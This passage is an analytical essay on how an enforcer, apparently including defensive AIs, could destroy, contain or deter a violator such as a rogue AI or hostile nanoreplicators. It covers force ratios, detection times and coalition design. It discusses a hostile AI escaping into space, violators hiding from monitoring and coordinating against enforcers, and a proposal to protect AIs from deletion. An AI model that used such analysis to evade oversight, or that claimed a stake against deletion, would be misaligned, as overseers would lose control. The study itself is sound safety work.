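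| Model | Enforcer's aim | Required multiple | With the safety handicap | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire | Destroy the violator | 1 | 1.4 | Everyone can see every target, and nobody retreats or rebuilds |
| Blind fire or single combat | Destroy the violator | 1 | 2 | The same, except that neither side can concentrate its fire |
| Hidden defender | Destroy 100 units in 10,000 km³ | 1.4 | 2 | Violators can fire across the whole region while staying hidden |
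| Hidden defender | Destroy 100 units in 1,000,000 km³ | 14 | 20 | The same |
| Many sites | Take 95% of 1,000 sites | 10 | 20 | The violator moves its forces in secret, and the larger force always takes a site |
| Many sites | Be certain of taking all 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | The same |
| Prediction | Predict a machine with n states | Roughly 2ⁿ states | Twice as many states | Only states count as memory, and the machine can't toss coins during play |

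Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The last row counts memory states and the others count fighting units, and spare memory can't make up for an enforcer's shortage of projectiles. The fighting rows also describe different aims. For example, an enforcer that takes 95 per cent of the sites may leave the violator enough to regrow from.

An average would also be a poor guide for an enforcer that doesn't know which model will apply. Suppose a violator is equally likely to fight in the open, where the enforcer needs 1.4 times the violator's force, or to scatter over 1,000 sites, where it needs 2,000 times that force to be certain of winning. The average is about 1,000 times, which is hundreds of times more than the enforcer needs in the first case and half of what it needs in the second.

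The violator may also be able to choose how it fights, and would then choose whatever is hardest for the enforcer. The enforcer therefore has to plan for the worst arrangement the violator could reach in time. It may do better to remove some of the violator's options, for example by watching likely hiding places, than to build enough force to defeat all of them.

### Destroying, containing and deterring

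Destroying a violator is usually the hardest aim, because the enforcer has to find every part from which the violator could regrow. Containment only requires stopping its growth. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out what containment requires for one kind of violator, microscopic robots that turn living matter into copies of themselves.

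Suppose each defender takes a time t to find and disable one replicator, each replicator takes a time τ to copy itself, and defenders and replicators all weigh the same. To hold the replicators' numbers steady, the defenders need at least t/τ times the replicators' mass. If t is ten seconds and τ is 1,000 seconds, one per cent of the replicators' mass is enough.

Freitas expected t to be much shorter than τ in most cases. This is reasonable when replicators are common, but scarce ones take longer to find. As with the hidden defenders that could rebuild, the enforcer may therefore need as many searchers to find the last few replicators as to find the first few.

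An enforcer could instead contain a violator by claiming the resources the violator would need to grow. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short forum post, proposes that defensive AIs should control enough resources to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. If this requires k times as many resources as everyone else has, the enforcer must control at least k/(k + 1) of the total. That share is 67 per cent if k is two, 91 per cent if k is ten, and 99.9 per cent if k is 1,000.

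The post's author worried that human institutions might keep defensive AIs on the Earth while a hostile AI escapes into space and builds a laser with a beam wider than the planet. A commenter replied that such a structure would be thin and fragile, so an AI on the Earth could wreck it with a projectile that took far less energy than the laser took to build. The post's author tended to agree, but thought an AI farther out would pose the same danger. An enforcer that can detect construction early and reach the site in time may not need to own as many resources.

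Deterrence depends on what the violator expects, so it may take no fighting at all. Suppose an agent would gain G by breaking the contract and getting away with it, and would lose L if the enforcer caught and beat it. If the chance of being caught and beaten is q, breaking the contract is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. If keeping the contract is worth nothing extra, a rational agent keeps it when

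qL > (1 − q)G,

which is the same as q > G/(G + L).

An agent that could gain as much as it could lose is deterred if q is above 50 per cent. If it could gain 100 times as much, q has to be above 99 per cent. An agent can't lose more than it has, so a tiny agent with a chance of seizing a planet is very hard to deter, although it may be easy to destroy. A large agent that stands to lose everything is deterred from stealing something worth one per cent of its possessions if q is above about one per cent.

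The value of q depends on both detection and force. Suppose the enforcer detects every violation and has R times the agent's resources, and Tullock's contest function gives it odds of winning of Rᵐ to one. It deters the agent if Rᵐ is greater than G/L. If the agent could gain ten times what it could lose, R has to be more than ten when m is 1, or 3.2 when m is 2. But if the enforcer detects only 80 per cent of violations, q can't be higher than 0.8, and no amount of force will deter an agent that could gain more than four times what it could lose.

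Punishing innocent agents weakens deterrence. If an agent that keeps the contract still has a chance f of losing L, deterrence requires (q − f)L > (1 − q)G. When G and L are equal and q is 75 per cent, deterrence fails once f reaches 50 per cent.

The agent must also believe that the enforcer will carry out a punishment that uses up the enforcer's own resources. Omohundro suggested that a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation", adding law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid imprisonment. This could spare the enforcer a long hunt for the last surviving copy. But a milder punishment makes L smaller, so the enforcer needs a higher q to deter the next agent.

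### How long a growing violator can be beaten

Omohundro listed three stages at which someone could stop a harmful system: before anyone creates it, early in its deployment, and after it has gained significant resources. He compared such systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to put out when small but extremely difficult to contain once they grow large.

A simple formula shows how much time the second stage allows. Suppose a violator has mass M and doubles every T hours. After t hours its mass is M × 2^(t/T). An enforcer with a fixed stock E can win as long as E is at least k times this mass, so the violator remains beatable for

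T log₂(E/kM) hours.

If the enforcer starts with a billion times the violator's mass and k is 100, it has about 23 doublings in which to act. If k is 10,000, it has about 17. For a violator that doubles every hour, an error of a factor of 100 in k therefore changes the time available by less than seven hours. An enforcer that needs 20 hours to find and reach the violator would arrive in time if k is 100, but too late if k is 10,000.

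By the same formula, surveillance can replace some force. An enforcer that finds the violator at a tenth of the mass gains 3.3 doublings, as much as it would from a tenfold larger stock or a tenfold smaller k. If the enforcer also grows but takes twice as long to double as the violator, it has twice as much time as one that doesn't grow. If it doubles as fast as the violator and starts with more than k times the violator's mass, it never runs out of time, but safety rules may forbid it to copy itself so freely.

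### What heat and sampling would reveal

Freitas estimated how soon defenders could detect replicators. The smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, its descendants could in theory convert all the Earth's living matter in a little over two hours. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would take about a month to spread around the world. If someone had planted them at a million sites, they would take about 40 minutes.

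Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules. To keep the Earth from warming by more than about 4 °C, the replicators would have to slow down until the whole process took around 20 months. This seems too low, since 20 months is his figure for the last doubling alone, and he says elsewhere that the heat-limited period lasts about twice as long.

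These long warning times depend heavily on how efficient the replicators are. Freitas cites Drexler's claim that building might in theory release as little as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The last doubling could then take only 14 hours while causing the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

The slow period also comes late, because if the replicators let the planet's average temperature rise to 27 °C, heat wouldn't slow them until their total mass reached about 50 million tonnes. At 100 seconds per copy, the smallest replicator could reach that mass in under two hours. The remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months, but an enforcer that needed ten times the replicators' mass would already need 500 million tonnes of machines when that period began.

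Replicators on the sea floor could feed on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide. Freitas calculated that existing instruments could detect their heat once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, if they were spread over the whole floor and copied themselves every 1,000 seconds. Slower replicators give off less heat per kilogram, so they would reach a larger mass before the instruments detected them.

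If an enforcer has ten million tonnes of machines and needs ten times the replicators' mass to win, it can beat at most a million tonnes of them. Against replicators that double every 1,000 seconds, it has about an hour and a half to defeat them after their heat becomes detectable. Replicators that take more than about 14 hours to double would already exceed the million-tonne limit by the time their heat was detectable, so the enforcer would have to find them by sampling the sea floor directly. At 20,000 tonnes there would be around 20 million replicators per square metre, so even small samples should contain some.

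Airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide would leave less time. Freitas estimated that they could block out the Sun two days after a single machine was released. Instruments that detect a one per cent loss of sunlight would give about three and a half hours of warning. Dust monitors able to detect a hundred-millionth of the final population would give about 14 hours by the same formula.

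Removing this dust would take little mass. Freitas proposed sweeping the atmosphere with fine nets carried by defensive robots that can't copy themselves. The robots and nets would weigh about 88,000 tonnes, while enough replicators to block all sunlight would weigh 370 million tonnes. The enforcer would therefore need only about 1/4,200 of the replicators' mass, because the replicators drift and don't resist. But one sweep would take 24 hours, far longer than the three and a half hours of warning. Freitas calculated that 10,000 times as much netting could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. It would weigh 44 million tonnes, about an eighth as much as the replicators.

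Freitas thought defenders would have three advantages while hostile replicators were still multiplying. Defenders can prepare large forces in advance. They can concentrate on fighting, while the replicators have to both copy and protect themselves. Disabling a complex machine also usually takes fewer resources than building one. These advantages could outweigh Omohundro's safety handicap for a while, but Freitas believed only the first would remain fully effective once the replicators stopped multiplying and began to destroy.

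His calculation for a human body shows how much early detection can matter. About 42 grams of hostile robots could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue, while one milligram would take around 60 years. The two amounts are only about 15 doublings apart. Checking every cell in the body once a day would take 100 billion monitoring robots, totalling about a tenth of a cubic centimetre. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 1,000 cubic metres of robots and ten gigawatts of power.

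Nobody has built any of these machines, and Freitas's replicators follow fixed programs. A rational agent could study the monitoring system, adapt to it, and hide longer before starting to grow.

Prevention avoids this race. Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with physical, non-biological replicators that forage for themselves, while allowing work on simulations. A book chapter published online by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, suggests letting researchers run any small experiment inside sealed laboratories but allowing only approved products outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* opposes broader attempts to block research in molecular nanotechnology, arguing that they would fail and mainly hold back responsible groups developing defences.

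### One dominant enforcer or a coalition

A single enforcer can act without waiting for others to agree, but it may face several violators at once. If ten equal violators act as one force, the enforcer needs ten times the resources it would need against one. If it can fight them one after another with aimed fire, it needs only √10 (about 3.2) times as much, so violators have a reason to coordinate.

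Agents that break the contract at the same time may also overwhelm deterrence. Suppose the enforcer can deal with five violators at a time, and each agent would gain twice as much from a successful violation as it would lose if beaten. An agent would certainly be beaten if it broke the contract alone, so it keeps the contract. If nine others are already breaking it, the agent's chance of being beaten falls to one half, below the two thirds needed to deter it, so it joins them. All the agents may therefore comply, or violations may be widespread, under the same enforcer, depending on what the agents expect of one another.

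*The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War* (Kress, Lin and MacKay, 2018) extends Lanchester's aimed-fire model to wars with three or more sides. Each side tries to maximise its own surviving force minus its enemies'. Either one side is strong enough to destroy all the others combined, or the war becomes a stalemate that gradually destroys everyone. If three equally effective sides have 40, 35 and 25 units, none can beat the other two together, so all are destroyed. A side with 51 units out of 100 can win even if all the others fire only at it, but only about 14 of its units survive. The model doesn't let the sides make peace, so it describes what happens after a social contract has collapsed.

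An enforcer strong enough to beat everyone combined can also rob them. The Foresight Institute chapter warns that people who watch others are often poorly watched themselves. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy raised a similar objection to proposals for a shield of defensive nanomachines. He argued that nothing could prevent the shield from malfunctioning and attacking the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body.

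In principle, an enforcer could stop any single agent while the others together could still stop it. Suppose the enforcer holds a share e of all resources and no other agent holds more than s. The enforcer can beat any one agent if e is at least ks. The others together can beat the enforcer if 1 − e is at least ke, so e can't be more than 1/(k + 1). Both conditions can hold only if s is no more than 1/(k(k + 1)), which requires at least k² other agents.

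| Required multiple (k) | Largest share for the enforcer | Largest share for any other agent | Fewest other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 4 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 100 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The table assumes that the required multiple is the same for everyone and that all the other agents unite against a corrupt enforcer. If some side with the enforcer, the limits have to be stricter.

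Agents could also police one another without a separate enforcer. In his 2009 slides, Omohundro favoured enforcement by groups, with limits on any individual's power and measures to prevent some kinds of collusion. If k is ten, any ten of eleven equal agents can stop the eleventh. If up to five might collude, the group needs at least 55 agents, so that the other 50 can stop them.

A coalition also has to stop its members from leaving the fighting to one another. Omohundro's slides list "punishing non-punishers" as a remedy. If anyone who fails to help punish a violator also counts as a violator, the rule also covers members who refuse to punish the refusers. Each member then does best by taking part, as long as the others do and the penalty for staying out is larger than the losses from fighting. But this arrangement can sustain a bad rule as easily as a good one. Omohundro noted that some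 social contracts go against every member's preferences.

### Enforcement and mutual benefit

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that a contract between humans and AIs should rest on mutual benefit instead of threats. In the paper's account, threatening an AI with destruction can work only if the AI values its survival and its designers permanently know more and have more physical power than it does. Sekatskaya expects the second condition to fail once AIs become faster and more intelligent than people. Threats also give an AI a reason to hide its real goals, which would reduce the enforcer's chance of catching it.

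The proposed "Synthetic Social Contract" would legally protect AIs from deletion and give them ownership of their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computers they need. An AI that attempted a violent takeover would then risk a secure existence for an uncertain gain. Sekatskaya adds that AIs would depend on human power grids and supply chains, but accepts that an advanced AI might eventually automate them.

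Such benefits could reduce the force an enforcer needs. If an agent gets value C from the contract and would lose it by breaking the contract, the deterrence condition becomes C + qL > (1 − q)G. Suppose the agent could gain 100 units by a violation or lose ten. Then q has to be above about 91 per cent if C is zero, but only above 50 per cent if C is 45. With perfect detection and Tullock's formula at m = 1, this increase in C reduces the enforcer's required resource multiple from ten to one.

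Owning property gives an AI more to lose, which makes it easier to deter, but also gives it more to fight with.

Sekatskaya's proposal still relies partly on force. If one AI attempted a takeover, the other AIs and humans would share an interest in suppressing it, and the AIs among them could match its speed. This is coalition enforcement, so it depends on the same required multiple and is open to the same collusion. Sekatskaya writes that no contract can guarantee peace. An agent that wants only destruction may value nothing the contract offers, in which case C is zero and only force can stop it.
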